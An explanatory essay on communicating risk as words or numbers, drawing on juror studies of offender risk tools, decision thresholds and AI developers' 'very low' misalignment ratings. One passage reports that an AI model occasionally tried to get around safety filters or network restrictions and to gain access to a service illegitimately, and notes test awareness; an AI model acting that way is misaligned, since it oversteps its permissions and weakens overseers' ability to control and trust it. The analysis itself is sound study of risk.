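Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, asked mock jurors whether to confine a sexual offender after his sentence. Expert testimony based on the Static-99R put the man at one of four risk levels, expressed either in words or in numbers. Jurors committed him more often at higher risk levels when the expert used words, but their verdicts did not follow the risk level when the expert used numbers.

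This agrees with Varela and colleagues' result and makes it more serious, since jurors who ignore the risk level when reaching a verdict ignore most of what the expert came to say. But the jurors who heard words seem to have reduced the four levels to two, "low" and "high", both in their verdicts and in how much risk they thought would justify commitment. When an evaluator deliberates over whether a man belongs in the second level or the third, the jury may either ignore the distinction or treat it as the difference between release and confinement.

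The jurors also overestimated the risk of reoffending in general, and did so most when the expert described a higher risk in words. Describing the risk in words made their verdicts follow the risk level, but it also led them to overestimate the risk more.

### "Medium risk" without a number

A separate group of experiments found more problems with categories than with numbers. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, 155 former jurors heard a recording of a psychologist testifying about a defendant. The testimony was based on an actuarial tool called the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. One group heard only that he was a medium risk. Another heard only which interventions would help manage his risk. Two groups heard a probability, and the last two heard a probability together with the category and the interventions.

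Both groups that heard no probability severely overestimated how likely the man was to be violent. Adding the category and the interventions to a probability did not cause this overestimation. Some of the people who heard a probability also received a bar chart and a medical example to explain base rates, but these made no difference. Everyone who heard a probability was also told briefly how often people in general commit violence, and that seems to have been enough.

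The probabilities helped jurors only with the periods they covered. Jurors who heard the expert's figures for violence over seven and ten years gave lower estimates for those periods. When the researchers asked about a period the expert had not mentioned, the format made no difference, and jurors in every group overestimated the risk. Palo Alto University quotes the researchers' impression that jurors "seemed lost" without the expert's guidance. An expert who expects a court to consider a man's risk over the rest of his life should therefore give a figure for a longer period, or explain why no reliable figure exists.

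The companion study gives weaker support for using numbers. *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019) tested how 103 former jurors understood an expert's estimate that the risk of violence was 17% over seven years and 31% over ten. Jurors who heard the numbers gave the lowest estimates, but every group overestimated the risk, with estimates from about 40% to 62%. A second experiment tried further ways of explaining the numbers to 199 people, mostly students, who also overestimated the risk, though by slightly less.

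People may give such high estimates for "medium" because they put the word in the middle of a scale from 0 to 100%, although the experiments did not test this explanation directly. The forensic clinicians who gave higher probabilities on an evenly spaced scale seem to have chosen their answers by position in much the same way. But a medium risk of violent reoffending, compared with other offenders, can be far below 50%, because most offenders in the comparison group were not violent again during the period.

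The format also had no detectable effect on the sentences the 155 jurors preferred or on their willingness to see the defendant released into the community. The researchers suggest that the seriousness of his crime may have mattered more. Jurors might also want the same sentence despite quite different views of a probability, particularly when the sentence is partly meant as punishment.

### Better ranking, worse estimates

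The two groups of experiments seem to disagree about whether jurors should hear a category because they tested different things. Varela and colleagues asked for ratings on a scale from 1 to 6, which can't be compared with the actual rate to see whether anyone's estimate was close. In the other experiments, former jurors all estimated the risk of the same man at the same risk level, so the results don't show whether they would have told him apart from a more dangerous man.

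To see how the two results could both be true, suppose two men have risks of 5% and 20%, and separate groups of jurors estimate each man's risk from either a category or a rate.

| | Actual risk | Jurors' estimate from a category | Jurors' estimate from a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man ("low") | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Second man ("high") | 20% | 70% | 27% |

Jurors who read a category give estimates for the two men that are 40 percentage points apart, while the estimates of those who read a rate are only two points apart. But jurors who read a category are wrong by 25 points about the first man and 50 points about the second, compared with 20 and 7 points for those who read a rate. The categories therefore improve the jurors' ranking of the men but worsen the calibration of their estimates.

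Krauss and colleagues' results fit this pattern best, because they tested both effects and found that words made verdicts follow the risk level but also increased the overestimates. The evidence that categories inflate estimates is a little stronger than the evidence that they improve ranking, because the 2023 study found that format did not affect how ratings followed risk. None of these studies had real jurors deliberate together after hearing experts from both sides.

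Which error matters more depends on the decision. A probation service that can visit only some of its clients needs to know whom to visit first, and categories may be good enough for that. A court in Washington State, where the legal threshold for confinement is 50%, needs the probability, because a man can be labelled "high risk" with a rate well below the threshold. A juror who takes "high" to mean 70% would confine him on the basis of the label.

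### Giving the words a fixed meaning

One problem is that the same words mean different things in different tools and to different people. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* reviews the limited research on this, most of it about sexual violence. Two similar tools may put the same man in different categories, or even rank a group of men in a different order. Even when two tools both put a man in the "high risk" category, professionals may interpret the phrase very differently.

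In 2017 the Justice Center of the US Council of State Governments published a proposal by Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues for a common language of five risk levels that every assessment tool used in prisons and probation could share. Each level comes with a description of the people in it and the problems they are likely to have. A probation officer who sees "Level III" in a report would then know what to expect without knowing which tool the evaluator had used.

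Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021), in *Improving Our Risk Communication*, checked how well the five levels suit the BARR-2002R, a tool that estimates the risk of any new offence. In data on 2,390 people, its scores corresponded reasonably well to four of the levels, but no score corresponded to the highest. In two other samples, totalling 1,081 people with a history of sexual offending, those in Levels II to IV mostly matched the descriptions of their levels. People in Level I, the lowest, had more of the problems linked to crime than the researchers expected from the description.

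These results are fairly good, but they also show the limits of a common language. A person can't reach Level V on the BARR-2002R however many risk factors he has, but another tool might put him there, so his label still depends partly on the evaluator's choice of tool. The finding about Level I matters because a description can mislead people just as a number can. An officer who trusts the Level I description might offer no help to someone who needs it.

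Shared levels also have the same problems as the rates behind them. A level defined by a Static-99R score would still correspond to different reoffending rates in the routine and high-risk samples. Jurors also can't tell from a shared level how large the risk is. "Level III" may sound less alarming than "high risk", which could be an advantage, but a juror who assumes it means the middle of the scale will make the same mistake as one who hears "medium".

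Scurich would rather abandon risk categories than standardise them. His empirical argument is that people don't agree on how much risk "high risk" means. He also objects on normative grounds. One possible objection of this kind is that any cutoff for "high" depends on a judgement about how much risk people should tolerate, and in a hearing about someone's liberty that judgement should come from the law or the court, not from the makers of the tool.

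This is a strong case against giving a court only a category, but a weaker case for giving it only a number. Laypeople also misunderstand relative risks, percentile ranks and reoffending rates, and Varela and colleagues' jurors made almost no use of the rates. The former jurors who heard a probability, a category and a management plan together did not overestimate the risk, unlike those who heard only the category. An expert could meet most of Scurich's objections by giving the rate first, then explaining which level it falls into and who chose the cutoffs. The court would then know what the cutoffs were, though it could still disagree with them.

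### What "very low" means for an AI model

AI developers use categories for some of their most important judgments, including those about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives the company's overall assessment that the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" substantially enabled by its models' misaligned actions is "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

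Anthropic partly defines this phrase by describing the kind of harm it means and how a model would have to contribute to it, but the assessment doesn't give a probability, a range or a period. One reader could take "very low" to mean one chance in 100 and another could take it to mean one in a million. Both could agree with Anthropic's wording even though their estimates differed by a factor of 10,000.

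The card does contain a small number that a reader might mistake for the missing probability of a catastrophe. While monitoring its staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to gain access to a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and Anthropic says they were aimed at finishing the user's task. That figure is an observed rate of minor misconduct. The probability of a catastrophe could be much lower or, over millions of responses and several years, higher.

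In the same card, Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk from people using the model to make known chemical or biological weapons as "low but still not negligible" once its safeguards are in place. In ordinary English this is more than "very low", but the words don't show how much more. An earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk of sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible", so it is unclear whether a risk Anthropic calls simply "very low" is negligible.

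### A rating that rose without changing, and then changed

For much of 2026, Anthropic used the phrase "very low" for models that it thought carried different risks. It kept the phrase for Mythos Preview, adding only that the risk was higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, likewise gives the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. These comparisons are useful because they reveal a rise that the category would have hidden, but they don't show its size. A risk could rise by a tenth, or from one in a million to one in 1,000, and still be called "very low".

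In August, in a new report on the risks of its models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, repeats the new rating, "low rather than very low". The company attributes the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the risk "remains" low.

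Anthropic moved its risk rating to "low" before it released Opus 5.5, citing what it had learned from the incidents. The change therefore doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5, although someone who compared only the two models' cards could reasonably conclude that it is.

It is also unclear how "increased uncertainty" changed the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic had thought the probability was about 0.1% and surely no more than 0.3%. After the incidents, it might have kept 0.1% as its best estimate but thought the true figure could be as high as 3%. Or it might have raised its best estimate to 1%. Either change could justify a move from "very low" to "low", but a regulator might best respond to the first with more testing, while the second would be a stronger reason to restrict the model.

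The harm being assessed may also have changed. The July assessment is about "significantly harmful outcomes", while the September summaries refer to catastrophic harm, which is presumably a narrower class of events. The difference may only be shorthand. But if the two phrases do mean different things, the probability of catastrophic harm was below "very low" in July, and its rise to "low" was larger than it looks.

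### Adding up words

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its overall rating with a series of claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that broadly affects its behaviour without Anthropic having noticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

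Four weaker judgments can add up to a stronger one if the evidence behind them is independent. But if they share a weakness, the combined case may be hardly stronger than the best of the four. For example, a model that recognises tests could distort the evidence for several judgments at once. Readers can't tell from the words alone how far Anthropic allowed for shared weaknesses.

A further claim is that catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance that a model has the problem, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the harm would be contained. The chance that a model has the problem and nothing would contain the harm is then 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. Another reader who chooses 1% and 80% gets 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2%. Both readings are reasonable, yet the results differ by a factor of ten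 after two steps. These are not Anthropic's numbers, and a model with the problem might never try to cause a catastrophe. The claims' headings give no figures, so a reader would need to check the report's separate section of definitions before using the claims in a calculation.

A developer can also carry an overall rating over from one model to the next. Anthropic's case for Opus 5 is largely that it is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and shows no more worrying signs of misalignment, so the earlier assessment still applies. This avoids repeating a long analysis for every release, but an error in the first assessment will carry over to all the later ones.

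*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism of an earlier release. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but argues that in places "the card's reassurance outruns the evidence". Its doubts about the "very low" rating include whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, whether the model knew it was being tested, and whether AI models are good judges of similar models. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 also showed elevated awareness of testing, though less than some other recent models, and thinks it unlikely that this undermined its conclusions. A probability would not answer these criticisms, but it would show how much the critic and the company differ in their confidence.

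Some of the categories in these cards are precautions, not findings. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, but admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, since a precaution can be worth taking even if the danger is unlikely. But a journalist who reports that the model "has" the capability presents a decision about safeguards as a fact. Any statement that a company can't rule out a danger needs the same care, because it is true whether the probability is 1% or 90%.

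Forensic evaluators who avoid probabilities have often said that research does not support such specific numbers, and that their apparent precision could mislead a court. This argument is even stronger for AI developers, because they have no record of past catastrophes to count. It is a good reason not to publish "0.1%" on its own, but developers could still write "very low, by which we mean somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 over the next year", which would show readers how uncertain the estimate is.

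## How a small probability becomes a decision

Even if an AI developer explained that "very low" meant less than one chance in 1,000, a regulator would still have to decide whether that was low enough. The probability above which a decision-maker acts is called the decision threshold. It depends on how bad it would be to act unnecessarily and how bad it would be to fail to act when action was needed.

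Suppose a court has to confine or release a man who will commit a serious offence with probability p if he goes free. Releasing him could turn out to be a miss, which has probability p. Confining him could turn out to be a false alarm, which has probability 1 − p. Confinement has the lower expected cost when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm),

where C stands for the cost of each mistake. Rearranging gives the threshold:

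p > C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If releasing someone who goes on to offend is as bad as confining someone harmless, the court should confine anyone whose risk is above 50%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. A court that uses a 1% threshold is therefore willing to confine 99 harmless people to stop one offender.

A threshold that low suits the airport metal detector in Mossman's example, where a false alarm delays a passenger by only a minute. By the same reasoning, the threshold for weekly meetings with a probation officer should be much lower than the one for confinement.

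The formula assumes that confinement always prevents the offence, and it gives no weight to the harm of confining a man who would have offended. Using it also requires somebody to say how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, which courts rarely do.

### What a false alarm costs

One way to weigh the harm of an unnecessary commitment against the harm of an attack is to ask people which they would rather suffer. Mossman and Hart (1993) did this in two small pilot studies, reported in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* Most people preferred three days in a psychiatric hospital to an attack by someone with a knife, but a substantial minority preferred the attack. Mossman and Hart concluded that these attitudes implied strict commitment policies, under which courts would release many potentially violent people.

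Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), asked members of the public how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median answer was one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and social class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

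Stevenson and Mayson count jail as a harm to everyone detained, including those who would have offended, because the law forbids punishing people before trial. The threshold for detention is then the harm of detention divided by the harm of the crime. The median person considers a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault, so the threshold for that pair is 100%. In studies of one widely used risk tool, the highest-risk defendants had only a 2.5% chance of being rearrested for violence within a month. A court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one violent offence, which by the median person's valuation would do as much harm as forty assaults.

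An offence forty times as bad as an assault could still justify this. Some people would consider a murder that bad, but most of the violence these tools predict is less serious. The survey answers are also hypothetical, and they leave out wider effects such as fear in a neighbourhood or the expense of running a jail. Stevenson and Mayson also acknowledge a moral objection, since many people think an arrested person's welfare should count for less than a victim's. They think this view is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, but admit the intuition is strong when someone has credibly threatened a particular person.

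### When jurors call 1% "likely"

Jurors in sex offender commitment trials seem to use much lower thresholds. For *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?* (2014), Knighton, Murrie and colleagues surveyed 153 jurors from 14 Texas trials just after they reached their verdicts. Texas allows commitment only if a man has a "behavioral abnormality" that makes him "likely" to commit a predatory act of sexual violence, but it does not define "likely". The researchers asked whether a man with a 1% chance of committing a new sex crime was likely to commit one, then repeated the question for higher chances.

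| Chance of a new sex crime | Jurors who called it "likely" | Harmless men confined for each offender, if this is the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53.6% | 99 |
| 15% | 81.7% | about 6 |
| 25% | 97.4% | 3 |
| 50% | 100% | 1 |

Jurors may have answered this way because they misunderstood the numbers. Other research has found that many people struggle with probabilities, and Texas jurors in an earlier study rated men with the highest and lowest risk scores as about equally likely to reoffend. But 46% of the jurors in this survey said no to 1% and yes to some higher figure, so at least those jurors were paying attention to the number. The order of the questions may also have mattered. A juror who has just agreed that 1% is likely can hardly say no to 15%, and starting with the lowest figure may have led some jurors to accept a lower figure than they otherwise would have.

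Another explanation is that jurors were judging how bad the crime would be and expressing that judgment as a probability. Knighton and colleagues cite research showing that people interpret words such as "likely" differently when the outcome is severe. On this account, a juror who calls 1% "likely" means that 1% is too much risk to take. That would be a normal use of the word, as when a doctor says a mole is "likely enough" to be cancer to be worth removing.

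The jurors may also have been defending the decision they had just made, since all 14 trials ended in commitment. Among jurors who had heard that the man's Static-99 score was in one of the two lower risk categories, 74% called a 1% chance likely, compared with 52% of those who heard "moderate-high" and 31% of those who heard "high". We would expect this pattern if jurors who had committed a low-scoring man needed a low threshold to justify their decision. However, the 43 jurors in the first group came from only four trials, and the details of those crimes could have made any risk seem intolerable. Among jurors who had heard a defence expert, 39% called a 1% chance likely, compared with 59% of those who had not, but that comparison also depends on just four trials.

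Whether 1% is a defensible threshold remains open. Suppose it refers to the risk of reoffending within five years, and the state confines each man for that long. At 1%, the state would have to confine 100 men, for a total of 500 years, to prevent one from reoffending. At 15%, the total would be about 33 years. Many people might accept 33 years of confinement to prevent a rape, but 500 is much harder to defend. A 1% threshold would also defeat the legislature's purpose, which was to reach only the most dangerous men. About 3.2% of sex offenders released from Texas prisons faced a new sexual charge within roughly five years, so the threshold would cover the average released man.

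(The jurors did not know that Texas then used only outpatient commitment, because the state kept those details from them. They were therefore setting a threshold without knowing the cost of a false alarm.)

The jurors' answers probably reflect mainly their judgment about severity and partly a wish to defend their verdict, but the survey cannot separate the two. Researchers could test this better by asking jurors how likely the man is to reoffend and, separately, how many harmless men they would confine to prevent one offence. They could also survey people who had not just voted to have someone committed, and do so in more than one Texas county.

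### What the law means by "likely"

Knighton and colleagues also compared how American jurisdictions defined "likely" in their sex offender commitment laws at the time.

| Meaning of "likely" | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| More likely than not (above 50%) | Florida, Iowa, Missouri, Nebraska, Washington, Wisconsin |
| Highly likely or substantially probable | Arizona, Illinois, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York |
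| Courts refuse to give a number | Federal system, California, Illinois, Kansas, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Virginia |
| No settled definition | District of Columbia, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas |

(Illinois appears twice because its appeal court required "much more likely than not" but also said that nobody should reduce this to a formula.)

Every juror in the Texas survey called a 50% chance likely, and 97% called a 25% chance likely. If jurors in Iowa or Wisconsin start with similar views, they will commit men whose risk is well below the legal standard unless the judge's instructions change their minds. Nobody has shown that instructions do this, and the Texas survey could not test it because Texas jurors had no definition of "likely" to follow.

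Under the formula, the 50% rule treats a needless commitment and a missed offence as equally bad. If a "highly likely" standard means 75%, it treats a needless commitment as three times as bad as a missed offence, which is unusual for a law against sexual violence. Legislators may have wanted strong evidence before the state confines a man who has finished his sentence, without intending any such ratio.

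California's Supreme Court instead held that the chance of reoffending need not be better than even, as long as the man presents "a serious and well-founded risk". North Dakota's Supreme Court refused to set a number partly to avoid "a contest over percentage points". Not setting a number allows judgment about how serious the threatened crime is, but it also means that one jury can release a man whom another would commit on the same evidence and the same estimate of his risk.

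Ordinary psychiatric commitment laws use similarly open phrases, such as "likely to cause harm" and "substantial risk", but many also require an overt act, such as an attack or a threat. In *Risky Business versus Overt Acts*, Mossman, Schwartz and Elam (2011) asked whether a court could commit someone who had done nothing violent solely because an actuarial tool gave a high probability of violence. Because of the overt-act requirement, they answered "in most jurisdictions, probably not". The requirement reflects an older legal idea that risk is present in a person's conduct and that a statistical forecast alone does not show it.

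Judges differ on thresholds as much as the laws do. For *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003), John Monahan and Eric Silver asked 26 judges what risk of violence would justify short-term commitment. The judges chose from five risk levels from a large study of psychiatric patients. Three would commit a patient at 1%, ten more at 8%, six more at 26%, and the other seven only at 56%. Half of the judges would therefore commit someone with an 8% risk. As Monahan and Silver point out, experts widely agree that choosing a threshold is a matter of policy, not science.

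### How people weigh small chances

The formula assumes that a 1% chance counts exactly one-hundredth as much as a certainty. Psychologists have found that people's choices often don't follow this rule. The best-known account is prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people act as if they had replaced each probability p with a decision weight w(p). In their 1992 version, the weight is

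w(p) = p^δ ÷ [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ).

For losses, they estimated δ at 0.69. If δ were 1, each weight would equal its probability.

| Probability of a loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 22% |
| 50% | 45% |

A person who follows this curve treats a 1% chance of loss as if it were about 4%. If his values imply a 4% threshold for confining someone, he would therefore confine people at 1%, and would confine about four times as many people per offence prevented as he thinks is right.

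Overweighting on this scale can't explain the Texas jurors by itself, because 4% is still far below what most people would call likely. The curve also comes from choices between gambles for money, and the figure for 0.1% extends it below the probabilities Kahneman and Tversky tested. They had noted in 1979 that people sometimes ignore extremely small chances, so the smooth curve is least reliable for the rarest harms.

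People often give rare outcomes too little weight when they learn the odds from experience. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues compared people who read the probabilities of two gambles with people who learned them by sampling outcomes on a computer. Those who read the odds tended to choose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, while those who sampled tended to choose as if they gave them too little.

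Small samples explain much of this difference. Someone who draws 20 times from a gamble with a 1% chance of a loss has an 82% chance of never seeing the loss. Similarly, a judge who has released 50 people, each with a 1% risk of serious violence, has a 61% chance of having seen no violence, and could easily conclude that the risk is zero. Engineers who have watched an AI model work safely for weeks could make the same mistake. A member of the public who has only read that the model fails once in 10,000 tasks might instead give the failure too much weight. The experiments used small amounts of money, so they are only indirect evidence about professionals or the public.

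Strong emotion may make people less sensitive to probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, and argues that people frightened of an outcome focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. In an experiment published in 2001 and often cited in support, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, or to avoid losing $20.

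| Threatened outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Loss of $20 | $1 | $18 |

Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the payment by less than half. But nobody received a shock, and people may find it hard to put a price on one. The evidence for the wider claim has also weakened. In a companion experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, with both either certain or at a 1% chance. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a large replication project, repeated this experiment with thousands of people and did not find the original effect.

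The Texas survey gives mixed evidence of probability neglect. The 54% of jurors who said yes to every question may have been neglecting probability, or may have had a threshold of 1% or less. The other 46% were plainly sensitive to the probability, even though they had just spent days hearing about sexual crimes. Probability neglect is therefore a reasonable worry when a risk is frightening, but a frightened audience may still be able to use a number.

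### What professionals do with a score

Clinicians who work with violent patients seem to use probabilities better than jurors do. *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers* (Hilton, Harris and colleagues, 2005) reports that the 60 clinicians in the experiment described earlier distinguished most between the two men's levels of security when they had the probability of violence stated. Without it, they tended to be cautious or even declined to decide.

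The cases were hypothetical, and the clinicians had to choose a level of security, which mainly requires putting the riskier man in the more secure place. A clinician can do that well without a defensible threshold for confinement. Still, the result suggests that withholding the number can do harm, because people who are unsure may confine both men to be safe.

Judges are free to ignore a score, and many do. Virginia gives its judges a risk assessment to help them divert low-risk drug and property offenders from prison. In 2016, 42% of the offenders who scored as low-risk received an alternative sentence. Individual judges diverted between 7% and 85% of their low-risk offenders.

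Of Virginia's 161 circuit judges, 85 answered a survey about their use of risk assessment in sentencing. About half said they always or almost always considered the assessment, and about a third said they usually did. One judge reported paying it very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." But seven in ten said alternatives such as drug treatment were less than adequate in their area, and three-quarters said having more of them would change their sentences. Local treatment resources correlated with how often judges used alternative sentences.

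A judge may believe an offender's low risk score and still choose prison. If the nearest treatment programme has a three-month waiting list, the alternative to prison is very little intervention, and the judge may think that reoffending has become more likely or that releasing someone who reoffends would be harder to justify. A better-calibrated tool would not change that decision.

Kentucky's judges changed their behaviour only briefly in response to risk assessments. A 2011 law required them to consider the assessments before trial, and in 2013 the state adopted the Public Safety Assessment. Stevenson analysed more than 1.5 million criminal cases in the state and found that the release rate rose after each change and then fell again. By 2015 it was lower than before the 2011 law. Judges who wanted to set cash bail for a lower-risk defendant had to give a written reason, but some just wrote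 "flight risk" or "danger".

New Jersey uses the same assessment but had a different result. Its pretrial jail population fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. One likely reason is that New Jersey gives judges a framework that matches each combination of scores with a recommended decision, so they don't have to set their own thresholds. But the state largely abandoned money bail at the same time, so we can't attribute the drop to the framework alone.

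### Jailing everyone in a category

Legislators can also set a threshold themselves, by requiring courts to presume certain defendants dangerous unless the defence proves otherwise. *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?* (Moore, Ferguson and Guerin, 2023) tested such rules on 15,134 people charged with felonies in the county that includes Albuquerque, New Mexico. Judges had released all of them for at least part of the time before their cases ended, so the researchers could count how many faced new charges and work out whom each rule would have jailed.

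| Rule | Released people it would jail | Charged with a new violent felony | People jailed for each one charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail everyone | 15,134 | 455 (3.0%) | 33 |
| Current charge is a violent felony | 5,986 | 228 (3.8%) | 26 |
| A 2022 bill covering serious violent offences and gun charges | 2,403 | 92 (3.8%) | 26 |
| Three or more past violent convictions | 970 | 46 (4.7%) | 21 |
| Top Public Safety Assessment score for new crime, plus violence flag | 453 | 30 (6.6%) | 15 |

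The broad rules do little better than jailing released defendants at random. Under the rule for violent felony charges, the state would jail 26 people to prevent one from committing a violent felony. Under the formula, a legislator could defend that only by judging the felony at least 25 times as bad as jailing a harmless person until the case ends. The risk score does better, but it would still jail 15 people for each one charged with a violent felony and miss 425 of the 455 people charged with one.

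The total benefit would also be small. People on release for a violent felony charge accounted for about 3% of the county's violent felony cases, so jailing all of them would prevent at most about 3% of violent felonies, assuming unreported crime follows the same pattern. A spokesperson for New Mexico's governor objected that nearly 100 defendants charged with new violent felonies meant nearly 100 victims and families. The objection is fair but incomplete. The rule would also jail people who would have harmed no one, and they are harder to see because newspapers don't report crimes that don't happen.

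Moore and colleagues count someone as a false positive only if he faces no new charge, even for shoplifting or drugs. Even by that generous standard, between 71% and 90% of the people covered by the rules they tested were false positives. But new charges are an imperfect measure of crime, since victims report only about half of aggravated assaults to the police, and some charges are mistaken. If the true number of violent felonies were twice the number charged, the state would jail about 13 people under the violent-charge rule for each violent felony.

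The results also describe only people judges had chosen to release. New Mexico's judges could already jail anyone prosecutors proved was dangerous, and they granted about half of the prosecutors' requests. The study is therefore good evidence against adding a broad rule to that system, but weaker evidence about what such a rule would do where judges had not already detained the most dangerous defendants.

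### Setting a limit for AI

Some safety regulators set numerical limits. In aviation, for example, engineers design large passenger aircraft so that a catastrophic system failure is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate this rate because they know how often individual parts fail.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered a similar approach for advanced AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might prohibit a model from raising the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They think risk thresholds are more principled than the usual capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do. But they think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to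 help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They would prefer regulators to ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

Under this formula, if a catastrophe is a million times as bad as needlessly delaying a model, the company should delay whenever the risk is above about one in a million. A test without failures can't show that the risk is anywhere near that low. By the 3/n rule, it would take three million realistic trials without a failure to put even the failure rate per trial below one in a million, and the risk over a year of use could be much higher.

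Uncertainty about the probability can also change the decision. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is 3%. Its average estimate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%.

With a threshold of 0.3%, the company should delay the release, although it thinks the risk is probably only 0.1%. A report that gave only the most likely value would lead to the wrong decision. (If more testing could show which value is right, the case for waiting is stronger still.)

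A capability threshold avoids some of these difficulties because testers can check whether a model has reached it before release, but it still depends on a judgment about risk. A company that decides to add safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon is making implicit assumptions about how many novices would try, how often they would succeed and how much harm would be acceptable. Unless it states those assumptions, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

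Companies can use the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, the code's safety chapter requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each major risk, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. The company must also define levels of risk in advance, explain which it would accept, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

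The code does not set a maximum probability. The estimates may be numbers or words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. The levels must refer to the model's capabilities, but they need not be defined with risk estimates. Two companies could therefore both follow the code while accepting very different chances of the same catastrophe.

The AI Act's duties for providers of these models began to apply in August 2025, with the European Commission's powers to enforce them following a year later. California's 2025 law on advanced AI also does not name a probability. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the scale of the harm, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people from a single incident, but describes the chance only as "foreseeable and material". Companies will have to interpret that phrase, much as Texas jurors had to interpret "likely".

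## How estimates of AI misuse are built and what they can tell a reader

A misuse estimate puts numbers on the assumptions behind a capability threshold, such as how many novices would try to make a biological weapon. Most such estimates multiply a chain of factors:

expected harm per year = people able to attempt it × share who try × chance of success × harm per success.

Tests of a model mainly provide evidence about one part of this chain, uplift, which is how much access to the model increases a person's success at a harmful task. Evidence about the other parts has to come from crime records, past disasters and expert opinion.

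Modest changes in several factors can have a large combined effect. If AI led to 20% more attackers, who each made 50% more attempts, succeeded 25% more often and did 20% more damage, the expected harm would be 2.7 times as large. Errors multiply too, so someone who overestimates each of four factors by 50% will overestimate the result by a factor of about five.

### One attacker and an epidemic

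*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how likely a lone attacker is to start an epidemic with a laboratory-made virus. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He defines a lone attacker as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

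He then asks how the risk would change if AI passed two tests. In one, AI coaching raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the other, AI helps such graduates write an attack plan that a panel of judges rates satisfactory. He assumes nobody adds new safeguards.

The table gives his central estimates for three groups of people, with an arrow wherever AI changes the estimate. The last row is the product of the other rows.

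| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed in real conditions | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able to | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
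| Attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

(Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his results only follow if it is the share who would succeed.)

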